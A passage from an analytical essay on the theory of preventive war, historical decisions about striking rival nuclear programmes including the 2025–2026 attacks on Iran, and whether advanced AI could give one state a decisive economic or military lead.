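| **50%** | 57% | 60% | 71% | 36% |
| **70%** | 69% | 33% | 66% | 16% |
| **80% or more** | Never | Never | Never | None |

The percentages depend on invented payoffs, and real states attack one another far less often. Debs and Monteiro do prove the direction of the effect, which is that better detection makes war less likely and makes the wars that do happen less likely to be mistaken. As the chance of detection rises from 50% to 70%, the target arms more often, because finding nothing is more reassuring when detection is good, so the attacker tolerates a higher risk before acting on suspicion. Above 80%, the target no longer gains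 by arming. Openness can therefore prevent war, although it may also expose secrets that a state needs for its defence.

When attacks are more effective, a larger share of them hit states that had no programme. An attack that stops a programme for ten years benefits the attacker more than one that stops it for two, so the attacker is willing to strike on weaker suspicion. The target responds by arming less often, but the attacker still has to strike just as often when it detects nothing, because otherwise the target would gain by arming. Halving the cost of the war in the example to 0.1 has much the same effect. With 50% detection, the target arms 33% of the time instead of 57%, but the share of mistaken wars rises from 36% to 60%.

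Repeated dealings, which can sustain cooperation in an arms race, may not help here. The stronger state could pay the target every year not to arm. But Debs and Monteiro show that these payments make war more attractive, because a successful attack would disarm the target without further payments. The arrangement can break down even if both states care a great deal about the future.

### Iraq in 2003

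Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American-led invasion of Iraq in a blog post, *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013). They argue that attacking could have been rational for Washington because it did not know what Iraq was doing, and they reject the common view that misperception or other irrational behaviour caused the war. The theory predicts that some preventive wars will hit states that aren't arming, so the invaders' failure to find an active nuclear weapons programme does not refute it.

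The political scientist David Lake replied on the same blog, The Duck of Minerva, that the model was an important addition to the theory, but he was not convinced by its account of Iraq. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, he objected that a rational model may predict a preventive war and still be the wrong model for the case. His earlier article on bargaining theory and the Iraq War had stressed errors of judgement in both governments. It had also pointed out that Saddam Hussein was trying to impress Iran and Iraq's Kurds as well as the United States, which may be why he did so little to dispel doubts about his weapons. A model with only two states leaves out Iran and the Kurds.

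Another objection, from Washington Monthly, is that an attack on a few nuclear facilities can hardly have been too expensive for the United States if it could afford to invade Iraq and occupy it for years, and that the plan from the beginning was to occupy the country and make it a democracy. The model can partly explain the occupation, since replacing a government might end a weapons programme for much longer than bombing would. But it doesn't explain why the United States would want a democracy in particular.

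The political scientist William Spaniel argued that imperfect information could not explain the war at all, because Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting began. The inspections raise a similar difficulty. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. If doubt caused the war, this report should have made an attack less attractive. In the model, a state may still attack after a clean report if it thinks inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme, but showing that American leaders thought so in early 2003 would require evidence from outside the model. The theory is a plausible account of how a rational government could have made this mistake, but it seems incomplete at best as an explanation of why this government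 made it.

### Weapons that spread

For Debs and Monteiro, the main thing a target can keep secret is whether it has a programme. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, consider a rival that is known to be seeking a new weapon but whose progress is uncertain. The rival has some chance of succeeding in each period. They conclude that a state that already has the weapon is more likely to attack if the shift in power would be large, likely and lasting.

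Their condition for war depends on both the size and the likelihood of the shift in power. Suppose the only owner of a new weapon would win a war with probability 0.9, falling to 0.5 if the rival also got the weapon. The yearly prize is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.95, and a war would cost each side 0.05 in every later year. The owner then attacks if the rival has more than about a 2.6% chance of getting the weapon each year. If the yearly cost to each side is 0.15, the threshold rises to about 13%. If the cost is 0.2 or more, the owner never attacks, even if the rival is sure to get the weapon, because the two sides together would lose at least as much from the war as the owner could lose from the shift.

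When a rival's chance of developing a weapon grows over time, a state that already has the weapon has a reason to put off war until the rival is close to success, though the rival may get lucky and finish early. The rival therefore has a reason to hide its progress. Bas and Coe find that war can break out even before either side has the weapon, if one of them expects to fall behind or to face a war later. They suggest that fears about Israel's nuclear programme contributed to the Six-Day War of 1967 in this way, but acknowledge that historians dispute the evidence.

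Bas and Coe's clearest example of their main result is the Musket Wars in New Zealand. Early in the nineteenth century, Maori tribes on the northern coast began to buy muskets from European ships. They then raided tribes further south that had none, killing or enslaving many people and driving others from their land. The fighting lasted nearly thirty years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes attacked because they expected the others to have muskets soon. The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that muskets had made raids easier and the raiders gained captives and land. Bas and Coe offer no direct evidence of what the tribes' leaders feared.

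In the debt model mentioned above, less probable but more extreme shifts are the most dangerous, which appears to contradict Bas and Coe's conclusion about likelihood. The two findings are compatible if they rest on different comparisons. Bas and Coe hold the size of the shift fixed and make it more likely, while the debt model seems to compare a moderate, probable shift with a huge, improbable one. A plausible explanation for the debt model's result is that a rising state can easily borrow against a likely gain but not against an unlikely one, since the lender may never be repaid. The historical evidence from major powers concerns interest rates, so this finding rests on the model alone. If this finding is right, it matters for technologies such as superintelligence, which might never arrive but could overturn the balance of power if they did.

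### Rising powers that nobody attacked

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if he was right, a list of wars is a poor test of the theory, because it leaves out the power shifts that passed peacefully. Those peaceful cases are also hard to judge. Nobody can directly measure what a war would have cost or how fast leaders expected a rival to grow, so any peace can be explained by assuming that the costs were high. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and he compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

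Britain's peaceful decline relative to the United States fits the theory fairly well. In Powell's version, if fighting destroys a tenth of what is at stake and both states are very patient, war occurs only if the rising state's chance of winning increases by more than about 11 percentage points in a single period. A rise of 60 points in one year would far exceed that threshold, but the same rise spread evenly over twenty years would be only three points a year. American power grew over decades, and Britain made small concessions over time. In 1896 it agreed to arbitration over Venezuela's border, as Washington had demanded, and in 1901 it gave up its right to share control of a canal across Central America.

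The Soviet atomic bomb is a harder case, because Washington expected a large shift and still did not attack. Some historians and political scientists think the war would have demanded too much. The United States had sent most of its army home, had few atomic bombs and did not know enough about the Soviet programme to destroy it with a limited strike. Others emphasise moral objections to an unprovoked war. Bas and Coe reply that the lack of preparation needs explaining too, since the United States rearmed in only two years once it decided to. They suggest that it was waiting because it seemed to have time. American intelligence thought a Soviet test was most likely by 1953 and improbable before 1951. Bas and Coe admit that their model cannot show which explanation is correct. Their explanation would be stronger with evidence that senior officials intended to reconsider an attack when the Soviet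 Union got closer to a bomb.

Germany's rearmament in the 1930s fits the basic model least well. Britain and France could see much of this rapid build-up, yet they did not attack while Germany was still weak. Powell emphasises how uncertain they were about Hitler's ambitions. In 1938 Alexander Cadogan, a senior British diplomat, was prepared to believe that taking Austria might be only the first step in a German expansion eastwards, but he warned against rushing to conclusions. In the model, this uncertainty should hardly have mattered, because any state that became so much stronger would use its strength to demand more. But it seems to have mattered, so beliefs about a rival's intentions can hold a state back even when the shift in power is large and rapid.

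The theory's firmest prediction is about very destructive wars. In the two-period example, the left side of the inequality can never exceed 1, so no shift is large enough to justify an attack that would do the declining state as much harm as losing a whole prize. A nuclear war would do far more harm than losing most things states quarrel about. This helps explain why the United States has watched China grow for decades without attacking it. It also means that a state considering force to stop a rival's nuclear programme has to act before the rival can retaliate.

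## What states did about rivals' nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are the best test case for this theory. A bomb can shift power suddenly, but building one takes years, so rivals usually have time to decide whether to stop the work. Many records of those decisions are now open for the older cases.

### The Soviet Union and China

Some Americans proposed using force against foreign nuclear programmes soon after the Second World War. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the atomic capacity of any country it did not fully trust before that country became dangerous. The United States instead sought international control through the Baruch Plan, which failed. The most public calls for war came after the Soviet test of 1949. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews,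 said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned him. The Air Force then suspended General Orvil Anderson as head of its Air War College because he had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases within a week if ordered to.

US Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly ruled out preventive war against the Soviet Union in June 1950, and President Truman did the same in September. NSC-68, the 1950 paper behind the American military build-up, doubted that an atomic attack would make Moscow surrender and expected that Soviet troops could still overrun most of Eurasia. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The military case against attacking weakened as the American arsenal grew, and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes that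 some prominent Americans called for strikes during the 1950s. President Eisenhower's government nevertheless rejected preventive war as policy in 1954. By then the Soviet Union could have retaliated with its own atomic bombs, so it is hard to tell how much of the restraint was moral.

Washington considered force against China's programme more concretely. President Kennedy's officials discussed hitting Chinese facilities with tactical nuclear weapons or sending in saboteurs from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman ask whether Moscow would act against the Chinese programme or tolerate American action, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. State Department planners argued against an attack. They expected the United States to remain far stronger than a China with a small arsenal, so they thought the shift in power was too small to justify the high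 political and military risks. President Johnson's senior advisers decided in September 1964 that they would rather see China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked, and China tested one the next month.

### Iraq and Syria

Israel feared an Iraqi bomb by 1977, when, as Fuhrmann recounts, it asked Iran to join it in striking Iraqi nuclear sites. Iran declined, but days after Iraq invaded it in September 1980, Iranian jets bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, doing minor damage. Prime Minister Menachem Begin then pressed for an Israeli raid. The heads of Mossad and military intelligence opposed it, as did the deputy prime minister, Yigael Yadin, and the opposition leader, Shimon Peres. They doubted that Iraq was close to a bomb, and they worried about isolation abroad and Israel's new peace with Egypt. Begin thought that Saddam Hussein would otherwise build several bombs and cause another Holocaust.

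Israeli jets destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin faced an election three weeks later and feared that his opponent, Shimon Peres, would never order the raid if elected. The timing therefore fits both a wish to stay in office and fear for Israel's security.

In 2007 Israel found that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Vice President Dick Cheney was in favour but found no support among Bush's other advisers. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the mission would have been easy but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification "would create severe blowback". American intelligence agencies were also unsure that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme. Israel bombed the reactor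 alone that September, and few leaders objected. The two governments had much the same information about the reactor, but a Syrian bomb would have been a far greater threat to Israel than to the United States.

### Iran

The campaign against Iran's programme started with sabotage. Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds. It may have ruined about a thousand of them, which Iran replaced. Experts generally attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The United States reportedly saw the operation partly as a way to dissuade Israel from an air strike. Because the operation was secret, outsiders know little about who argued against it.

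By early 2025 Iran had lost much of its protection. Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and its allies Hamas and Hezbollah, and the Assad government in Syria had fallen. Axios' *Trump team's Iran divide* (2025) describes a camp, including Senators Lindsey Graham and Tom Cotton, that concluded from this that Washington should demand the full dismantlement of Iran's nuclear programme and, failing that, attack Iran or support an Israeli attack. President Trump at first refused to back an Israeli attack. The Forward, citing the New York Times, reports that opinion in the administration turned against a strike after the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance objected. Gabbard warned that an Israeli strike could start a wider war and draw in the United States.

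Barnes, Haberman and Swan write that Trump and his aides became more supportive of an Israeli strike on Iran as the CIA reported that Israel meant to attack regardless. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States later bombed three nuclear sites. Gabbard had testified in March that Iran's leader had not authorised a bomb. Trump said of her testimony, "I don't care what she said," and insisted that Iran was very close to having one.

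He then announced that the sites were "completely destroyed", but a leaked intelligence analysis estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months (Fortune, 2026). Before June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. After the strikes, Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, which were the most important to inspect. The agency lost track of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which could be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further.

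The decision to attack Iran again in 2026 is unusually well documented, though mostly through anonymous interviews. According to The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), which reprints New York Times reporting, Israeli prime minister Binyamin Netanyahu met Trump and his advisers in the White House on 11 February. He argued that delay would make action harder, because Iran would build more missiles and use them to shield its nuclear programme. This is almost exactly the theory's argument for preventive war. But Netanyahu also told them that the Iranian government could fall, which American intelligence officials considered unrealistic.

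Hegseth, now the strongest advocate of war in the cabinet, said that the United States would have to deal with Iran eventually and might as well do so now. Vance preferred no strikes because he feared regional chaos, the loss of scarce munitions, a blocked Strait of Hormuz and the anger of voters to whom Trump had promised no new wars. General Dan Caine, the top military adviser, warned about munitions and the strait but took no position. Secretary of State Marco Rubio preferred economic pressure but did not try to talk Trump out of war. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Gabbard warned that killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, could produce a government more eager for nuclear weapons.

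Trump's envoys had offered Iran free nuclear fuel for the life of its programme. Iran rejected the offer, but the envoys told Trump that they could probably negotiate something else if they had months to do it. He instead ordered the attack on 27 February, after intelligence that Khamenei would be meeting other leaders above ground. The timing therefore depended more on the chance to kill Khamenei than on any Iranian step towards a bomb.

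Trump said that Iran posed imminent threats. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the IAEA had no evidence of renewed enrichment or an active plan to build a bomb, but the agency could not rule them out either. On the day of Trump's order, it reported that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026). Debs and Monteiro's model predicts more wars when a state cannot see what its rival is doing, and the 2025 strikes had made Iran's programme much harder to see.

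The war began on 28 February and killed Khamenei. Intense fighting lasted until a ceasefire in April. In June, when Israel was preparing a large new wave of strikes, five countries in the region asked Trump to restrain Netanyahu, according to Trump's account in Axios' *Behind the scenes* (2026). The United States and Iran signed a memorandum that month to end hostilities, but it soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz. The United States resumed large-scale strikes on 8 July, as the Russian state agency TASS reports in *US waiting for Iran's next move on ending war*, and then turned to economic pressure. It was still blockading Iranian ports in early December, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

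The two attacks did not eliminate the programme. *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (Kelsey Davenport and Shagheyegh Chris Rostampour, Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that Iran still has nuclear material and that the IAEA, which has no access to the bombed sites, reported regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to tunnels thought to hold enriched uranium. *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* (JNS) reports that the IAEA has never inspected a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan and does not know exactly where it is. Iran refuses to restore normal inspections while the United States threatens it, and Trump said in November that he did not need a deal.

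### What made an attack more likely

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) looked for a pattern in all known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Many of the attacks came during wars. Allied forces raided a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr power station in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991.

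States were more likely to attack a rival's nuclear programme, or seriously plan to, if the two had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged. Fuhrmann and Kreps think each of these conditions makes a rival's bomb more frightening. Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone, for example, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. President Kennedy expected China's form of government to make it more belligerent with a bomb (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*). All the strikes on states without nuclear weapons hit non-democracies, although democracies including Australia, Britain, France and India had also built or considered building the bomb.

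Past violent conflict had a large but imprecisely measured effect on the odds that a state would attack a rival's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, and other researchers reproduced both numbers in 2020 from the original data and code. In a logistic regression, that coefficient would multiply the odds by about 17, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to over 120. Attacks are so rare that even 17 times the usual odds would leave an attack unlikely in most years.

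Surprisingly, the study found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to keep states from attacking. Yet several governments have given those reasons for holding back. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute, and Fuhrmann writes that Indian officials feared condemnation. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk a war to stop North Korea's programme, but it worried about the military consequences and settled for a diplomatic bargain. This evidence may be compatible with the study's result, because the data include serious plans to attack, so a government that drops its plan for fear of retaliation still counts as a case. Fear of retaliation may therefore do much more to stop leaders from ordering an attack than to stop them from considering one.

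In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran's nuclear programme less likely than the news coverage implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an overt war with Iran. Israel and Iran exchanged direct fire in 2024, and Israel attacked the programme the next year, which fits the pattern. But the 2024 fighting may have mattered because it made Iran easier to attack, not only because it made Iran more threatening. The Washington Institute reports that Israel's strikes that year destroyed radars protecting Tehran and nuclear sites.

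The study excluded rivals that already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities during a border crisis in 1969, five years after China's first test, but did not attack. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in the 1991 war, when Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons, but the missiles landed far from it. These cases show that a nuclear arsenal does not rule out an attack, but they are too few to show how much it reduces the risk.

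### Whether attacks worked

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime raids were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important facilities were. In 1991, for instance, American planners were unaware of some Iraqi sites. Strikes were most effective when the target was still far from having a bomb, which is also when international law gives them the least support.

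It is hard to measure how much the raid on Osirak delayed Iraq. Its supporters can cite the destruction of the centre of Iraq's programme and France's refusal to provide further nuclear help. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), argues that Iraq had not intended to make plutonium for weapons in that reactor. It wanted the experience in case it later acquired a more suitable reactor free of inspections. After the raid, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons with far more focus and determination, and it was on the threshold of being able to make them when the 1991 war interrupted it. It might have reached that point anyway, since the raid came early in a long war with Iran that also gave Saddam Hussein reason to want a bomb. Still, Iraq's progress over the next decade makes it hard to call the raid a lasting success.

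Braut-Hegghammer expects the effect of an attack to depend on how advanced the programme is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive. A state that can already make the material for a bomb can recover faster, and the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. In 2011 she named Iran as a country that an attack might push towards a weapon, but nobody outside Iran can yet say whether one has.

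States have also targeted the scientists working on rivals' nuclear programmes. In *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, Jordan and Whitlark collected nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed such scientists. Israel killed at least 14 in its June 2025 attack on Iran, while also bombing the country's nuclear facilities, and openly claimed responsibility. Jordan and Whitlark doubt that such killings can end a programme by themselves. Iran may have thousands of other nuclear experts, and the deaths can turn scientists into martyrs and strengthen support for a bomb. But killing a few people with rare skills could delay a small programme, and the attacker may expect only a modest delay.

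### Denial without an attack

Governments more often try to keep the bomb from others by controlling what they can buy or by threatening to withdraw protection. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), the historian Francis Gavin argues that the United States made keeping nuclear weapons from other states, friends as well as enemies, a central aim of its foreign policy. After India used a Canadian-supplied research reactor to prepare its 1974 nuclear test, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of sensitive technology. Fuhrmann cites research that supports the reasoning behind such controls. It found that states that received foreign help with civilian nuclear programmes were on average more likely to pursue and acquire weapons, especially if they later faced an international crisis.

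Allies are especially vulnerable to pressure to give up nuclear programmes. Gene Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that the United States got West Germany to give up its nuclear ambitions in the 1960s by threatening to withdraw the troops that protected it. The United States also pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plutonium separation plant and twice made Taiwan stop work that could have led to a bomb. These governments depended on the United States for their security, so getting a bomb might have left them less safe if it meant losing American protection.

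The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that countries with much to lose from American sanctions are unlikely to start a nuclear weapons programme, because the threat of sanctions deters them. The countries that the United States actually punishes are mostly those that expected to withstand them, so sanctions seem less effective than they are if one looks only at those countries.

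A 2015 agreement capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67% in return for sanctions relief, but the United States left the agreement in Trump's first term, and Iran later enriched to 60%. In September 2025 European powers restored United Nations sanctions, partly because Iran would not resume full cooperation with inspectors. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* reports that Iran responded by halting an inspection agreement it had reached earlier that month. Economic pressure was safer than bombing, but it also reduced outsiders' ability to monitor the programme.

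### How often states attacked

The American debate over the Soviet Union, Fuhrmann's survey and the recent attacks on Iran together include ten nuclear programmes that a rival considered attacking when the two states were not already at war.

| Programme | Who considered an attack | Attacked outside an existing war? | Did the state build a bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union** | United States | No | Yes |
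| **China** | United States, Soviet Union | No | Yes |
| **Israel** | Egypt | No | Yes, though it has never confirmed this |
| **South Africa** | Soviet Union | No | Yes, and later dismantled its arsenal |
| **India** | Pakistan | No | Yes |
| **Pakistan** | India | No | Yes |
| **North Korea** | United States, South Korea | No | Yes |
| **Iraq** | Israel | Yes, in 1981 | No |
| **Syria** | Israel | Yes, in 2007 | No |
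| **Iran** | Israel, United States | Yes, in 2025 and 2026 | No evidence that it has |

Rivals attacked three of the ten programmes, but that share overstates how often states act on the motive, because many had a reason to attack and never seriously considered it. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, identify the states most likely to consider a preventive attack as those that each potential nuclear state saw as direct threats to its security. By that standard the Soviet Union had a motive to stop Britain and France, yet Fuhrmann lists no Soviet plan to attack either. Adding those two programmes lowers the share to three in twelve. The share of years in which a state with a motive attacked is far smaller, since most of these rivalries lasted for decades.

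All seven programmes that rivals considered attacking but left alone produced bombs. Comparing them with the programmes that were attacked may overstate how well force works, because attackers may have struck where success looked easiest. Iraq and Syria each depended heavily on one reactor, and Iran had lost much of its air defence. West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan never built a bomb either, though nobody attacked them to prevent it.

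## Whether advanced AI could give one state a decisive lead

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and never allowed the United States to dominate the Soviet Union. The case for eliminating a rival in AI depends on an AI lead being larger or longer-lasting than that. Writers on the subject call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom made well known in *Superintelligence* (2014). He set a high standard, requiring a lead large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination".

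### From faster research to domination

The argument that advanced AI could give one state a decisive lead usually has four steps. First, AI speeds up AI research. Second, the leading developer therefore improves its systems faster than its competitors do, and the gap widens. Third, its country turns the better AI into military or economic power. Fourth, rivals fail to copy the technology or find a defence in time. The argument depends on all four. If each step had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four holding would be about 41%. At 50% each, it would be about 6%.

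In Bostrom's version, the outcome depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. If the transition takes days and the projects are months apart, the leader finishes before the runner-up starts. If it takes decades, rivals have time to copy the leader, and several powers will probably complete the transition at about the same time. A transition of months or a few years could produce either result, because rivals in past technology races were often about that far apart. Bostrom also considered why the United States had not used its nuclear monopoly to take over the world. He thought a superintelligent machine might be much less restrained than human governments by doubt about the outcome and problems of coordination.

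Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected automated researchers to compress a decade of progress in AI algorithms into a year or less, and superintelligence to then speed up weapons research. He compared the resulting advantage to that of the coalition in the Gulf War of 1991, which crushed a large Iraqi army with a technological lead of a few decades. If AI made military research ten times faster, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of progress at the old pace. Aschenbrenner thought such a lead might even let a state destroy an opponent's nuclear deterrent. He also warned that American laboratories guarded their secrets so poorly that China could steal the lead.

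### AI's contribution to AI research

Developers have reported some direct evidence for the first step. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had found an improvement that cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. This is the feedback loop the argument describes, though on a very small scale. In a survey for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers estimated that the company's AI made them about 50% more productive.

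Estimates of this kind can be badly wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 programming tasks. The 16 developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. METR reported in early 2026 that newer tools probably did save time, but a fair comparison was difficult because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. These results describe weaker systems than those now in use. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that coding agents now played a crucial role in AI engineering, and that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle were arguably visible.

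Faster engineers do not speed up research by the same amount, because the work that AI can't do limits the overall pace. If AI does half of the work on a new model ten times faster and the other half is unchanged, the project takes 55% as long, making it about 1.8 times faster. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the project goes about 5.3 times faster. An intelligence explosion therefore depends heavily on automating the last few tasks, including choosing experiments, and on having enough computing power to run those experiments.

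There is less evidence on how much AI speeds up science outside AI research. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, found very few measurements of this effect and no sound way to project them forward. The paper comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in its technology being seen as important, but the paper also quotes sceptics. One of their worries is that AI could slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories, so that researchers keep those theories longer.

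### The distance between leaders and followers

Followers have so far stayed fairly close to the leaders. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In 2025 it had estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best models overall. Both estimates use test results from released models, so they miss any lead a developer has in unreleased ones. They may also understate the gap if followers' models do better on tests than in practical work.

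A follower can catch up with fewer resources because it knows what works. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that spends extra time reasoning before it answers. The announcement alone, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, made such systems much easier to reproduce. When a company sells access to its AI, others can also train their models on its answers. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

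Secrecy might work better after AI has replaced most human researchers. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that leaks would then be rare, because no employee would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. The reader concluded that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. The argument is plausible for spying but weaker for rivals who buy a product and take it apart.

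A developer's lead can also grow while its rival's lag in months stays constant. A seven-month lag is modest at the present pace, but if AI progressed ten times faster, the same lag would equal nearly six years of progress at the present pace. Pruet and colleagues add that AI models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If that continues, the first developer to reach one important threshold will probably be the first to reach many.

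### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might also become dominant without using force. Suppose it has 25% of world output and grows 30% a year while everyone else grows 3%. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at one third and rises by about 26% a year, so the country reaches 90% of world output after about 14 years. But if the others also start growing 30% a year two years later, its share stops rising near 35%, because everyone is then growing at the same rate.

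The result changes if growth accelerates. In the last row below, the leader grows 30% in the first year and its growth rate doubles every year after that. The others grow 3% for two years and then follow the leader's path.

| Leader's share of world output | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader grows 30%, others stay at 3%** | 35% | 46% | 57% |
| **Leader grows 30%, others follow two years later** | 35% | 35% | 35% |
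| **Growth keeps accelerating, others follow two years later** | 40% | 70% | 95% |

The advantage of a head start depends on how much the leader can grow before its rivals reach the same point. At 30% annual growth, output rises by only 69% in two years. To hold 90% of world output with a two-year lead, the country in this example would have to increase its output more than fivefold every year. With a seven-month lead, its output would have to double about every six weeks.

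Such speeds are far outside past experience. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes even 30% annual growth as wholly unprecedented, and as plausible but far from certain by 2100. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly, but finds it plausible that AI labour and physical infrastructure could both double in weeks at the limits of technology.

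Forethought's reason for expecting acceleration is that AGI, together with robots, would let a country spend its output on making more workers. More workers would produce more output, which could pay for still more workers. Forethought represents this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* sets how strongly growth responds to size. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so the larger economy grows faster. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2, another with 1, and *k* is 0.05 a year. After five years their outputs are 4 and 1.33, so the first is three times as large. After nine years they are 20 and 1.8, which is 11 times as large. In year ten the formula gives the first country infinite output, so it can only describe growth until some physical limit intervenes.

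Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade with one another grow more as a single large economy would. If the United States had 25% of world output and everyone had the same AI, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States might reach that level if its lead in AI raised its share of world output the way the industrial revolution raised Britain's, which rose eightfold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

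Cutting off trade would be expensive at first. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to recreate the work of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print them. Forethought thinks a country might accept a few weeks or months of slower growth in return for lasting dominance, or decouple gradually to avoid a sudden loss.

Forethought takes the spread of technology more seriously as an objection. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. For instance, AI systems might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. To prevent this, Washington would have to block sales that made Americans richer. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large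 and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. It thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries.

A leader could also claim unowned resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that controlled the solar system could become far richer than any economy confined to one planet. But this requires already having an enormous industrial lead. Competition for these resources would more easily make existing dominance permanent than create it, unless a modest lead on earth were enough for one country to take most of them.

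An economic lead might also last without an intelligence explosion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two economies that differ in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Wide use can generate experience that improves the AI and profits that pay for more hardware. In thousands of simulations with different assumptions, the follower caught up when technology spread easily or investment was slow to adjust. When this feedback was stronger, even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that companies can deploy it reliably, so it leaves out two of the main reasons for doubting that the feedback would be strong.

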